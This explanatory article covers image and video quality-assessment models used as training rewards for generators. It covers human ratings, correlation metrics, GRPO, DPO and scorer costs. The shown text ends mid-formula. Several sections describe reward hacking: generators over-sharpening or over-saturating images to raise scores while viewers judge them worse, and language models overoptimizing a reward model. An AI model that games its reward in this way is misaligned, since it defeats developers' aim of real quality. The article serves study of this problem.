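# Image and video quality models as training rewards for visual generators, and how generators exploit them

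## What quality models measure and how a score becomes a reward

Image quality assessment (IQA) is the task of predicting by computer how people would rate an image's quality. Video quality assessment is the same task for video. Engineers wanted these predictions so that they could, for example, compare compression methods without paying a panel of viewers every time. More recently, developers of image and video generators have used the predicted rating as a reward, the number that training tries to raise, and adjusted the generator until its pictures score higher. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of training for a current text-to-image model. One reward covers how well the picture matches the prompt (the user's text description), another covers aesthetics, and a separate one for portraits covers facial attractiveness and the realism of skin and hair.

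### From ratings to a mean opinion score

Every quality model starts from pictures that people have graded. Hosu, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *KonIQ-10k*, describe how to collect such grades at scale. They selected 10,073 photographs from a pool of about ten million and hired crowd workers to grade them on a five-point scale running from "bad" to "excellent". Of the 2,302 people who took part, 1,459 passed the screening. Most of the others failed a quiz, or hidden questions later on, whose answers came from professional photographers. The team also threw out people who disagreed badly with everyone else, and people who kept clicking the same button. Each photograph ended up with at least 120 grades. The team stretched each worker's grades to a common range of 1 to 100 and took the average, which is the mean opinion score (MOS):

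$$\text{MOS}_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the grade that person $i$ gave image $j$, and $n_j$ is the number of people who graded that image.

A MOS from this many people reliably measures the crowd's opinion. Ghadiyaram and Bovik (2015), in *Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality*, gathered over 350,000 scores on 1,162 photographs from mobile devices. *Perceptual Quality Prediction on Authentically Distorted Images Using a Bag of Features* (2016) reports that when they later split each image's raters into two random halves, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.99. Experts may disagree with the crowd, however. Hosu and colleagues compared their crowd with 11 professional photographers on 187 images, and on 50 of them the crowd's average fell more than two standard deviations from the experts'. The crowd rated 27 of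 those 50 lower than the experts did, and 11 of the 27 had a shallow depth of field, with part of the scene out of focus. Crowd workers marked these images down for blur that the photographers saw as an artistic effect.

That disagreement falls roughly on the line between technical and aesthetic quality. Technical quality is freedom from blur, noise, compression damage and similar faults. Aesthetic quality is how pleasing an image looks, whatever its technical condition, so a grainy snapshot can still have high aesthetic quality. Hosu and colleagues asked workers to rate technical quality and gave them a list of faults to watch for, including noise, blur, over-sharpening and over-saturation. But before the rating began, the team had discarded photographs whose brightness, colourfulness, contrast or sharpness was more than three standard deviations from the mean. The ratings therefore cover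 moderate over-sharpening but are of little use for judging extreme over-sharpening.

Aesthetic and technical ratings push a generator in different directions when used as rewards. *UniPercept* (2025) tried both on FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image model. The aesthetic reward mainly raised aesthetic metrics, while the technical reward brought larger gains in measures of sharpness and clarity. Those gains are computed scores, so they show how each reward shifted the generator but give little evidence of whether viewers liked the results.

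Quality measures also differ in what they take as input. A full-reference metric, such as PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS, measures how far an image departs from a known original, while a no-reference model takes only the image to be judged. For video, *CompressedVQA-HDR* (2025) lists VMAF as full-reference and DOVER as no-reference. Full-reference metrics can be used on compressed films and on clean photographs deliberately degraded to train a restoration model, but not on an image generated from a text prompt alone, because it has no original. A reward for how that image looks has to come from a no-reference model.

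### Checking a model against people

Researchers normally judge a quality model on a fixed test set, images with known MOS that they kept out of training. Hosu and colleagues trained on 7,058 photographs, used 1,000 to choose between versions, and tested on the remaining 2,015. They then computed two correlations between predicted scores and MOS. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Researchers often fit a smooth curve to the predictions first, so a model that uses its scale oddly loses little. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so only the order counts. With no ties among $N$ images, *Q-Hawkeye* (2026) gives it as

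$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between image $i$'s rank by MOS and its rank by predicted score. Take five invented images:

| Image | MOS | Rank by MOS | Predicted score | Rank by prediction | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 1 | 74 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 70 | 2 | 79 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 62 | 3 | 60 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 45 | 4 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 30 | 5 | 36 | 5 | 0 |

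The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. (Pearson correlation on the same numbers is 0.94.) Suppose instead that the model ranks E, the worst picture, first and gets the order of the others right. The sum becomes 20 and $\rho$ drops to 0. With $N$ images, the same mistake gives $\rho = 1 - 6/(N+1)$, or 0.997 for a test set of 2,015. A model can therefore have a high correlation on a large test set and still make a few gross mistakes, and training can push the generator toward images that trigger one of them.

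The correlation also depends on the kind of pictures in the test set. The model in *KonIQ-10k* reached a Spearman correlation of 0.921 on its own test photographs and 0.825 on Ghadiyaram and Bovik's. The drop can be much larger. *CompressedVQA-HDR* reports a correlation of only 0.05 for NIQE, an older no-reference measure, on a database of high- and standard-dynamic-range video.

### How a generator makes an image

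Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives. In training, the developers add a known amount of random noise to a real picture, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the process runs the other way:

1. Start from pure noise.
2. Have the network estimate the noise, given the prompt.
3. Remove part of it, and repeat until a clean picture remains.

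Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used 50 such steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. In that model, the steps operate on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Flow-matching models, now the dominant variant, predict a direction from noise to picture instead of estimating the noise, but this makes little difference to how a reward is used.

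An autoregressive generator works more like a language model. It represents a picture as a sequence of tokens, which are codes from a fixed vocabulary, and generates them one at a time, each conditioned on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Video Generation Models* that video generators come in the same two designs, with a compressed representation that spans time as well as space. They also explain that rewards are used because a video generator tends, after its initial training, to reproduce the average web video, including its motion blur and dull composition.

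### Four ways to steer a generator with a score

The most direct method is reward backpropagation. A quality model built as a neural network is differentiable, so one can compute how a tiny change to each pixel would change the score. Clark and colleagues carry that gradient back through the decoder and the denoising steps into the generator's weights $\theta$, which they then adjust to raise the expected reward

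$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\,r(\text{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\,\big]$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x_T$ the starting noise and $r$ the reward. Running the gradient back through all 50 steps turned out to be worse than stopping after the last one or few, partly because gradients can explode along a long chain. ReFL, the earlier method from *ImageReward* (2023), breaks off at a random late step, estimates the finished picture in one jump and scores the estimate. Gradients make for very fast training. Against the LAION aesthetic predictor, an aesthetic quality model, Clark and colleagues report raising scores more than 200 times faster than earlier reinforcement learning did. The gradient points towards whichever pixel changes raise the score, though, and some of those may do nothing for a viewer.

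Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs only the score itself, so it also works with rewards that have no usable gradient. *OR Else* (2026) traces the method to DeepSeekMath, a paper on language models, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted it to flow-matching image generators. The generator makes a group of $G$ images $x_1, \dots, x_G$ for one prompt $c$, and the reward model scores each. The advantage of image $i$ is

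$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R(x_i, c) - \text{mean}\{R(x_1, c), \dots, R(x_G, c)\}}{\text{std}\{R(x_1, c), \dots, R(x_G, c)\}}$$

Training makes the steps that led to images with a positive advantage more likely and the steps that led to the others less likely. Flow-matching models normally produce the same image from the same starting noise, so Liu and colleagues add random noise at each step to vary the images within the group. They also add a KL penalty, which grows as the trained generator's output distribution moves away from the original generator's.

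Dividing by the group's standard deviation means that, when a group is nearly uniform, score differences too small for any viewer to see affect the generator's training as strongly as differences everyone can see. For example, four images that score 60, 62, 64 and 66 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four images that score 60.0, 60.2, 60.4 and 60.6 get the same advantages.

A score can also supply preference pairs. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes two images for one prompt, a winner $x^+$ and a loser $x^-$, and minimizes

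$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^+ \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^+ \mid c)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^- \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^- \mid c)}\right]\right)$$

The trained generator $\pi_\theta$ should favour the winner over the loser by more than a frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does; $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the strength. The probability of a finished picture is intractable for a diffusion model, so the version that *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes applies the comparison along the denoising steps. *D2PO* (2026) notes that either people or another model may pick the winners. If a quality model picks them, the picture with the higher score wins, and the size of the gap does not affect the calculation.

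Finally, one can leave the generator unchanged, make several images and keep the one with the highest score. Clark and colleagues include a "best of 16" baseline of this kind, which requires generating sixteen images for each one kept. Selection can only return images that the unchanged generator could already make, which limits both the benefit and the damage a misleading score can do. None of the training methods has such a limit built in.

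### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes it as scores going up while people judge the images to be worse.

Suppose a portrait generator is trained on a technical quality model that scores sharp photographs higher than blurred ones. At first the eyelashes become crisp, and viewers would agree that the images are improving. Once the blur is gone, the generator can still raise its score by adding contrast around every pore and wrinkle, and the score keeps rising even when the cheek looks like bark. Sharpness is a low-level cue, an image property measurable without knowing what the picture depicts. Contrast, saturation and fine texture are others. The same texture would be correct on a tree trunk, and a measure of sharpness alone cannot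 distinguish the two cases.

Hacking can go beyond low-level cues. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) lists over-saturated colours, exaggerated object features and unnatural layouts among the typical signs, and detecting the last two requires recognizing the objects. Liu and colleagues also include a loss of diversity. A model that scores one image at a time cannot detect that the generator now makes nearly the same picture for every request.

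### Quality models and preference models

Much of the best-known evidence on reward hacking in image generators comes from preference models, which differ from quality models. A preference model learns from people's choices between generated images, usually together with the prompt. *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024) recounts that PickScore was built from a web application whose users picked the better of two generated images. The model from *ImageReward* learned from 137,000 expert comparisons. Because the prompt is part of the input, a preference model's score combines how good the image looks with how well it matches the prompt. A quality model like Hosu and colleagues' learns from ratings of single pictures, often ordinary photographs, and takes no prompt.

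The literature does not separate quality models from human-preference models. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) lists aesthetic models among the preference models. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) group two preference models, HPS and PickScore, with an aesthetic predictor and DeQA, a model of technical quality. The distinction matters for interpreting their experiment, in which training the generator Janus-Pro on HPS produced unrealistic, over-saturated images. Clark and colleagues had already found that training on HPSv2, from the same family, made images more colourful and less photorealistic. Both experiments used preference models. Training on a quality model might well have the same effect, since the LAION aesthetic predictor and HPSv2 are both built on the image encoder CLIP, but neither experiment tested this.

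## How quality models compute a score, and why they are cheap

Nearly all quality models compute a score in the same three steps, though the models vary greatly in size. The code first shrinks the picture, crops it or cuts it into pieces to fit the network. A network pretrained for another task, such as naming objects or matching pictures to captions, then turns the pixels into features, which are lists of numbers describing the image. A final part, trained on human ratings, turns the features into one number. Each step loses some information about the picture, and a generator trained on the score gets no feedback about what was lost.

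### Scores from CLIP features

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Each network outputs a vector called an embedding, and training pushed the embeddings of a picture and its caption to point in similar directions. Captions mostly describe a picture's subject and style, so an image embedding carries a lot of information about both.

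The LAION aesthetic predictor, which Christoph Schuhmann released in 2022, adds a tiny network to CLIP's image encoder. The steps are:

1. Shrink the picture until its shorter side is 224 pixels, and keep the central 224 × 224 square.
2. Cut the square into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and run them through the encoder, which has about 300 million parameters and outputs 768 numbers.
3. Scale those numbers to a vector $e$ of length one.
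4. Pass $e$ through five small layers, with about 0.93 million parameters between them, to get a rating on a scale of roughly 1 to 10.

In the published code there is no nonlinear operation between the five layers, so together they amount to a single weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot e + b$$

Since $e$ always has length one, the score is highest when $e$ points in the same direction as $w$. The weights $w$ are the same for every picture, so the highest-scoring embedding is the same for every prompt.

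Schuhmann trained the small layers on about 250,000 photographs from AVA, which members of a photography-contest website had rated. The training set also included rated logos and rated pictures from AI generators of 2022 or earlier. The shrinking step removes most of the fine detail from a 1024 × 1024 image, because each remaining pixel replaces about 21 original ones. Anything outside the central square of a wide picture is cut off.

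CLIP-IQA (2023) uses CLIP's text network as well, and in its basic form its developers needed no quality ratings at all. The code computes the cosine similarity between the image embedding $v$ and the embeddings of two opposed phrases, "Good photo." ($t_1$) and "Bad photo." ($t_2$), and converts the two similarities into a share:

$$s = \frac{e^{\tau \cos(v,\,t_1)}}{e^{\tau \cos(v,\,t_1)} + e^{\tau \cos(v,\,t_2)}}$$

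The scale $\tau$ comes from CLIP's training and is about 100, which makes the score very sensitive to small differences between the similarities. If the similarities are 0.21 and 0.20, the score is 0.73, and if the first rises to 0.22, the score becomes 0.88.

CLIP-IQA uses a convolutional version of CLIP with the position codes removed, so it can take a picture at its original size. With other pairs of phrases, the same model can score brightness or mood. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, describe it as covering both perceived quality and the abstract emotions that an image provokes. A later variant, CLIP-IQA+, keeps the network fixed and learns the two phrases, as vectors, from the KonIQ-10k ratings.

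### Scores from patches

Shrinking a picture can hide the blur or noise that a technical quality model should detect. MUSIQ, which Google researchers published in 2021, avoids this by processing the picture at its original size along with two smaller copies, which keep the original proportions and have longer sides of 384 and 224 pixels. It cuts all three versions into 32 × 32 patches. A 1024 × 1024 image gives 1,024 patches at its original size, plus 144 and 49 from the copies. The model adds a code to each patch for its rough position and another for the version it came from. A transformer (a network whose attention layers combine information across all patches) turns the 1,217 patches into one summary vector, and a final layer computes the score from that vector.

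MUSIQ loses less of the input than the other image models here. Its main loss comes at the end, where one vector represents the whole picture. The developers trained separate versions on four sets of ratings, three of technical quality (including KonIQ-10k) and one of aesthetics (AVA), so users also need to know which version they have. A model trained on one set of ratings can predict another set poorly. *OmniQuality-R* (Lu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) lists a Spearman correlation of 0.726 for the AVA version on AVA but only 0.228 on TAD66K, another set of photographs rated for aesthetics.

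MANIQA (2022) deals with detail differently. It takes a 224 × 224 crop at the original resolution and divides it into 784 patches of only 8 × 8 pixels. Its attention layers work in two directions, across positions in the crop and across feature channels. Two small branches then give each patch $i$ a score $s_i$ and a weight $w_i$, and the result is the weighted average:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

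MANIQA's weights let the face in a portrait count for more than the plain wall behind it. However, each pass scores a single crop, which covers under 5% of a 1024 × 1024 image. The published test procedure averages the scores of 20 random crops, which covers more of the picture but takes 20 times the computation, and still no single pass includes the whole composition. MANIQA was designed to assess faults made by GANs, an older kind of image generator. Its main training set, PIPAL, contains the output of GAN-based restoration methods alongside ordinary distortions, whereas most of the other models learned technical quality from photographs alone.

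### Scores from rating words

Q-Align (2023) and DeQA-Score (2025) both start from mPLUG-Owl2, a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. It has about 8 billion parameters, roughly 7 billion of them in the language component. The code pads the picture to a square and resizes it to 448 × 448 pixels. The model also receives a fixed question about the picture's quality and is trained to answer with one of five words: bad, poor, fair, good or excellent.

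If the code simply kept the most likely word, the model could give only five different scores. So it takes the model's raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_5$ for the five words, converts them to probabilities and averages the word values from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent):

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \cdot \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{z_j}}$$

For example, a picture with probability 0.6 on "good", 0.3 on "fair" and 0.1 on "excellent" scores 3.8.

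Q-Align and DeQA-Score turn mean opinion scores into training targets differently. Q-Align divides the rating range into five equal intervals and labels each picture with the word for its interval. On a scale from 1 to 5, everything between 3.4 and 4.2 is "good", so pictures rated 3.5 and 4.1 have the same target, while pictures rated 4.1 and 4.3 have different ones. DeQA-Score keeps more of the information. It treats each picture's ratings as a bell curve with their mean and spread, and uses the share of the curve nearest each word's score as the target. With a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the target is about 0.57 "good", 0.29 "fair", 0.12 "excellent" and 0.02 "poor". The model is therefore trained on how much raters disagreed, but its final score is an average that doesn't show the disagreement.

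DeQA-Score is trained on ratings of technical quality from datasets such as KonIQ-10k. Q-Align has separate versions for technical quality, aesthetics and video, and one version trained on all three. These models accept text, but no model described so far receives the generator's prompt, so a flawless picture of a cat gets a top score even if the user asked for a dog.

### Scores for video

A ten-second clip at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 30 frames per second contains over 600 million pixels, so a video quality model has to discard almost all of that data. Older designs ran an image network on the frames and combined the results. VSFA (2019), for instance, takes features from ResNet-50, a standard object-recognition network. According to Antsiferova and colleagues, it combines them over time with a recurrent unit and a step that gives weight to the lowest frame score. The worst moments of a video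 therefore lower its score more than they would in a plain average.

FAST-VQA (2022) is fast because its network processes only a small part of each frame, about 2.4% of the pixels at 1920 × 1080. It lays a 7 × 7 grid over the frame, takes one 32 × 32 patch from each cell at full resolution, and joins the 49 patches into a 224 × 224 mosaic. The mosaic breaks up most objects, but it preserves blur, noise and compression blocks because nothing is shrunk. It also preserves flicker and shake because the patches come from the same places in successive frames. The network has about 28 million parameters and was trained on roughly 28,000 rated videos from LSVQ, a large collection of internet clips.

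Such a mosaic shows noise well but little of the composition. DOVER (2023) therefore combines two networks, with about 56 million parameters in total. One estimates technical quality from the mosaic, and the other estimates aesthetic quality from the whole frame shrunk to 224 × 224. In the DOVER paper, the overall score is a fixed weighted sum, 0.572 times the technical score plus 0.428 times the aesthetic score. A developer can use the two scores as separate rewards, but if the overall score is the only reward, a gain in one can offset a loss in the other.

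### Parameters, memory and accuracy

*MR-IQA-2* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compiles correlations for quality models trained on the same KonIQ-10k photographs. The table below lists their Spearman correlations and approximate parameter counts. The memory figures cover only the weights, at two bytes per parameter. AGIQA-3K is a set of 2,982 AI-generated images with human ratings, and none of these models were trained on it.

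| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | KonIQ-10k test photographs | AGIQA-3K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSIQ | 27 million | 0.05 GB | 0.929 | 0.630 |
| CLIP-IQA+ | 100 million | 0.2 GB | 0.895 | 0.685 |
| MANIQA | 135 million | 0.3 GB | 0.834 | 0.636 |
| Q-Align | 8 billion | 16 GB | 0.940 | 0.735 |
| DeQA-Score | 8 billion | 16 GB | 0.941 | 0.729 |

On ordinary photographs, MUSIQ comes within 0.012 of DeQA-Score with about a three-hundredth of the parameters. On generated images, the gap is about 0.1. The second comparison matters more when choosing a reward for a generator, and there the smaller models are clearly worse at ranking pictures. Neither column shows what happens once a generator starts training on the score.

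The table also shows that some quality models need a lot of GPU memory. MUSIQ's weights take up almost none, but Q-Align or DeQA-Score needs 16 GB before processing any images, in addition to the generator's memory (about 24 GB for FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters). With GRPO, the scorer can run on another machine and send back only the score. A large scorer is much more of a problem with reward backpropagation, which also has to keep the scorer's intermediate results in memory.

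### Gradients and labels

Small size would be of limited use for reward backpropagation if the models had no usable gradient. They generally do have one. Antsiferova and colleagues worked with 15 no-reference models, 13 for images and 2 for video, among them CLIP-IQA, MANIQA and NIMA, and computed the gradient of each score with respect to the image. They used the published code and patched it where necessary to enable gradients. Patches of this kind are usually minor. Scoring code often resizes the image with a tool that does not track gradients, or switches tracking off to save memory, and neither is a property of the model. (The team wanted the gradients for attacking the models, and the ease of getting them helps an attacker as much as a developer.)

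The average over rating words is differentiable too, so Q-Align and DeQA-Score can in principle supply gradients. The backward pass typically takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, which is easy to manage with MUSIQ but harder with a model with 8 billion parameters.

Quality models also save human labour. A training run of 1,000 steps with 64 images per step produces 64,000 new pictures. Grading each one 120 times, as was done for the KonIQ-10k photographs, would take about 7.7 million grades, and people could not grade each step's images before the next step. A quality model is trained on existing grades and needs no new ones to score these pictures, but this relies on people's judgments of the training pictures carrying over to the new ones.

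### The cost of scoring one training run

The time a small scorer takes can be roughly estimated by counting operations. A transformer performs about two operations per parameter for each patch or token it processes. The LAION predictor has about 300 million parameters and 257 inputs (256 patches plus a summary), so one image takes roughly 155 billion operations. That takes 3 milliseconds on a GPU that sustains 50 trillion operations per second, about a third of the theoretical peak of an NVIDIA RTX A6000. By the same estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 84 milliseconds to process 300 tokens of image and question and return its rating-word probabilities in a single pass.

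Measured times can be much longer. Li and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter language model trained on KonIQ-10k ratings takes 0.8 seconds to score an image's quality on one A6000. If time grows in proportion to size, a 7-billion-parameter model of the same kind would take about 1.4 seconds.

| Scorer | Time per image | GPU time for 64,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor, estimated | 3 milliseconds | 3 minutes |
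| 7 billion parameters, rating word only, estimated | 84 milliseconds | 1.5 hours |
| 4 billion parameters, measured by Li and colleagues | 0.8 seconds | 14 hours |
| 7 billion parameters, scaled from that measurement | 1.4 seconds | 25 hours |

The estimates leave out loading and resizing the images, and good batching could reduce the times in the last two rows, so the figures are reliable only to about an order of magnitude. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 500.

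Whether 25 GPU-hours is a lot depends on how much compute the rest of the training run uses. In *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) report the time per training step for the same generators under different rewards. They trained FLUX.1-dev (images) and Wan2.1-T2V-14B (video) with GRPO on 32 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, generating 9 images or 6 videos per prompt.

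| Reward model | FLUX.1-dev, seconds per step | Wan2.1, seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 102 | not timed |
| HPSv3 | 103 | not timed |
| UnifiedReward | 109 | not timed |
| VideoReward | not timed | 285 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 124 | 328 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 143 | 336 |

The first two rows and VideoReward are fixed scorers, which output a number directly. UnifiedReward-Think and UnifiedReward-Flex write out their reasoning first. All six are preference models or general reward models, so the table gives no direct evidence about quality models such as MUSIQ or DeQA-Score. PickScore builds on a CLIP model of about 1 billion parameters and HPSv3 on a multimodal language model of about 7 billion, yet the larger one adds only one second to a training step of more than 100 seconds. Most of the step goes to other work, mainly making the images and updating the generator.

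At 102 seconds per step, 1,000 steps take about 28 hours, or roughly 900 GPU-hours across the 32 GPUs. Even the 25 hours in the bottom row of the earlier estimate are less than 3% of that, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different GPUs and probably different numbers of images per step. A tiny scorer's speed therefore matters less than it might seem when the generator is as large as FLUX. It matters more in photo restoration, where the network being trained may be small and may produce its picture in one pass, so a slow scorer could easily take longer than the rest of the training step.

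Training takes noticeably longer when the reward model writes out its reasoning. A step with UnifiedReward-Flex takes 41 seconds, or 40%, longer than one with PickScore, which adds about 11 hours on all 32 GPUs over 1,000 steps. Part of the extra time comes from making more judgments. Wang and colleagues have UnifiedReward-Flex compare images in pairs, so nine images require 36 comparisons, while a fixed scorer needs only nine scores. On video, the increase over VideoReward is 18%, because generating the videos already takes so long.

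The UnifiedReward-Flex paper considers the extra time for written reasoning reasonable. On UniGenBench, which tests how well images follow their prompts, FLUX.1-dev's score rose from 59.4 to 74.0 when trained with UnifiedReward-Flex and fell slightly, to 58.6, with PickScore. But quality models do not measure prompt following, so this result does not support adding written reasoning to a reward for sharpness or noise.

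A slow judge can take up a large share of the computing time when the model being trained is small. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter quality model whose criticisms are passed to an image editor, and a judge then scores the edited picture. Training the quality model alone took about 2 hours per pass through the data on eight GPUs. When four of those GPUs ran the editor and the judge instead, a pass took about 12 hours. Each pass involves editing and scoring about 42,000 pictures, from six attempts at each of 7,046 training photographs. At the reported speeds, this takes about 20 GPU-hours, nearly half of it for the judge.

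### Quality models that write out their reasoning

Several recent quality models give an explanation before the number. OmniQuality-R is one of them. Lu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal language model with about 7 billion parameters, and had it rate technical quality, aesthetic quality or the match between a picture and its prompt. They first trained it on written analyses of images. Then they applied GRPO to the quality model itself, having it produce 16 answers per question and rewarding each according to how close its score $\hat{s}$ came to the human rating $s^*$:

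$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat{s} - s^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.8$, a near miss still earns most of the reward. The ratings for this stage covered 10,000 images from AVA, 7,000 from KonIQ-10k and 10,000 from EvalMuse, a set of generated images rated for how well they match their prompts.

OmniQuality-R is about the same size as Q-Align but needs much more computation per image. Q-Align gets its five probabilities from one pass, while OmniQuality-R needs a further pass for every token it writes. The analyses in its training set average 346 tokens for KonIQ-10k and 478 for AVA. At two bytes per parameter, each pass reads about 14 GB of weights from the GPU's memory, which takes an A6000 around 18 milliseconds, so 346 tokens would take about 6 seconds for a single image. Processing many images together shares the reading among them and greatly reduces the time per image, but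 the model still has to write every token. Sampling words also breaks the gradient between the pixels and the final score, so a generator can learn from such a model through GRPO or preference pairs but not through ordinary reward backpropagation.

Lu and colleagues use OmniQuality-R, a quality model that writes out its reasoning, to guide generators at test time without retraining them. In one experiment, they generated 20 images for each of 50 prompts and kept the one with the best combined technical and aesthetic score. If the model's answers are as long as those in its training set, scoring takes over 800 tokens per image, or about 16,000 for each image kept. Other quality models scored these images slightly higher than the ones Q-Align selected. For example, Q-Insight, which also writes out its reasoning, gave them 4.26 against 4.17. The reported spreads are about 0.2, and no people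 judged the images.

Writing an explanation does not reliably improve a model's ratings of generated images. When Lu and colleagues tuned several language models on the same mixture of ratings, OmniQuality-R had the highest average Spearman correlation over six technical quality datasets, at 0.773 against 0.764 for Q-Align. On AGIQA-3K, however, it scored 0.758, below Q-Align at 0.776 and DeQA-Score at 0.806. In the comparison that Li and colleagues compiled, with training on KonIQ-10k alone, the explaining model did better, with Q-Insight at 0.766 and both rating-word models below 0.74. The ratings a model is trained on seem to matter at least as much as whether it explains its scores.

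A reward model may also be able to benefit from written analysis without generating it for every score. Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) argue in *Joint Reward Modeling* that models which write text are a poor fit for large-scale reinforcement learning, because they must generate a new analysis for every image and their scores are often less stable. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model for image editing to rank edits as people had and, at the same time, to reproduce 200,000 critiques written by GPT-5. For scoring, they drop the part that writes text and keep only the small layer that outputs the scores.

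This model agreed with human choices on EditReward-Bench 85.1% of the time, against 79.2% for the same model trained on rankings alone, and both use the same compute per score. When the team shuffled the critiques so that they no longer matched their images, agreement fell to 68.3%, so the gain evidently came from the critiques' content. The model predicts preferences and takes the editing instruction as input. Nobody has tested whether critiques would help a model of blur, noise or aesthetic appeal as much. The approach also doesn't reduce the memory needed to hold the model's 8 billion parameters.

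## Why a score that predicts ratings well can mislead a generator

A quality model's correlation with human ratings measures how well it predicts ratings for one set of images, usually photographs selected by a research team. A generator makes its own images, and training pushes it towards whichever ones score highest. The model can be almost perfect on the photographs and badly wrong on the generator's images, even when neither the model nor the training code has a bug.

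### A worked example

Suppose that true quality $q$ depends only on sharpness $s$:

$$q = 2s - s^2$$

A completely blurred picture has sharpness $s = 0$ and quality 0. Quality peaks at 1 when $s = 1$, then falls as halos and gritty texture appear, returning to 0 by $s = 2$. Suppose also that the rated photographs have sharpness spread evenly from 0 to 1, so some are too soft but none are too sharp.

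The developers now fit the best straight line to the ratings. Its slope is the covariance of $s$ and $q$ divided by the variance of $s$. Both equal 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line has to pass through the averages, which are 1/2 for sharpness and 2/3 for quality, and that makes the intercept 1/6:

$$\text{score} = s + \tfrac{1}{6}$$

By the usual standards, the score is an excellent quality model on these photographs. Its Pearson correlation with quality is $\sqrt{15/16}$, or about 0.97. The Spearman correlation is 1.00, because score and quality both rise with sharpness over the whole range. The score is never off by more than 0.17.

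| Sharpness | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 0 |

A generator trained on this score moves down the table. Its pictures improve until $s = 1$. Between 1 and 2, the score climbs from 1.17 to 2.17 while true quality falls from 1 to 0. The score rises at the same rate before and after $s = 1$, so a developer watching only the reward curve would not see that quality had started to fall.

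A test set with sharpness spread evenly from 0 to 2 would have exposed the problem, because the correlation there is exactly zero. A few over-sharpened photographs would not have been enough. If sharpness were spread evenly from 0 to 1.2, one photograph in six would be past the peak, yet the best-fitting line would still slope upwards (at 0.8) and its Pearson correlation with the ratings would be 0.93.

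Real quality models are mostly neural networks, which can fit curves, not just straight lines. But a network can learn where the curve turns only if its training data includes rated pictures from beyond the peak. KonIQ-10k has few such pictures because it excludes the most extreme photographs.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. One of them, adversarial Goodhart, requires another party with its own goals, which poorly describes a generator following a training rule. The other three are relevant to quality models.

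Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. If the score is true quality plus independent random error, the highest scores are due partly to quality and partly to chance. When quality and error are normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score times the square of the Pearson correlation between score and quality. At a correlation of 0.9, a 1-point gain in score brings an average quality gain of 0.81 points. This shortfall is disappointing but harmless, because average quality still rises with the score.

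In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The sharpness example is of the subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, in which a simple fit works in the observed range but fails outside it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two types to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal type as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes abruptly.

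Causal Goodhart arises when a score is correlated with quality but does not cause it. Skilled photographers tend to own good lenses and to compose well, so sharp photographs may have better composition on average. A model can learn this correlation and predict ratings more accurately as a result, but sharpening a badly composed picture does not improve its composition.

The best-known measurements come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judges. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices, and a language model then trained on the smaller models' scores. The stand-in's score rose at first and later fell, while the training reward kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the trained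 and original language models, and $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants, the stand-in's score followed

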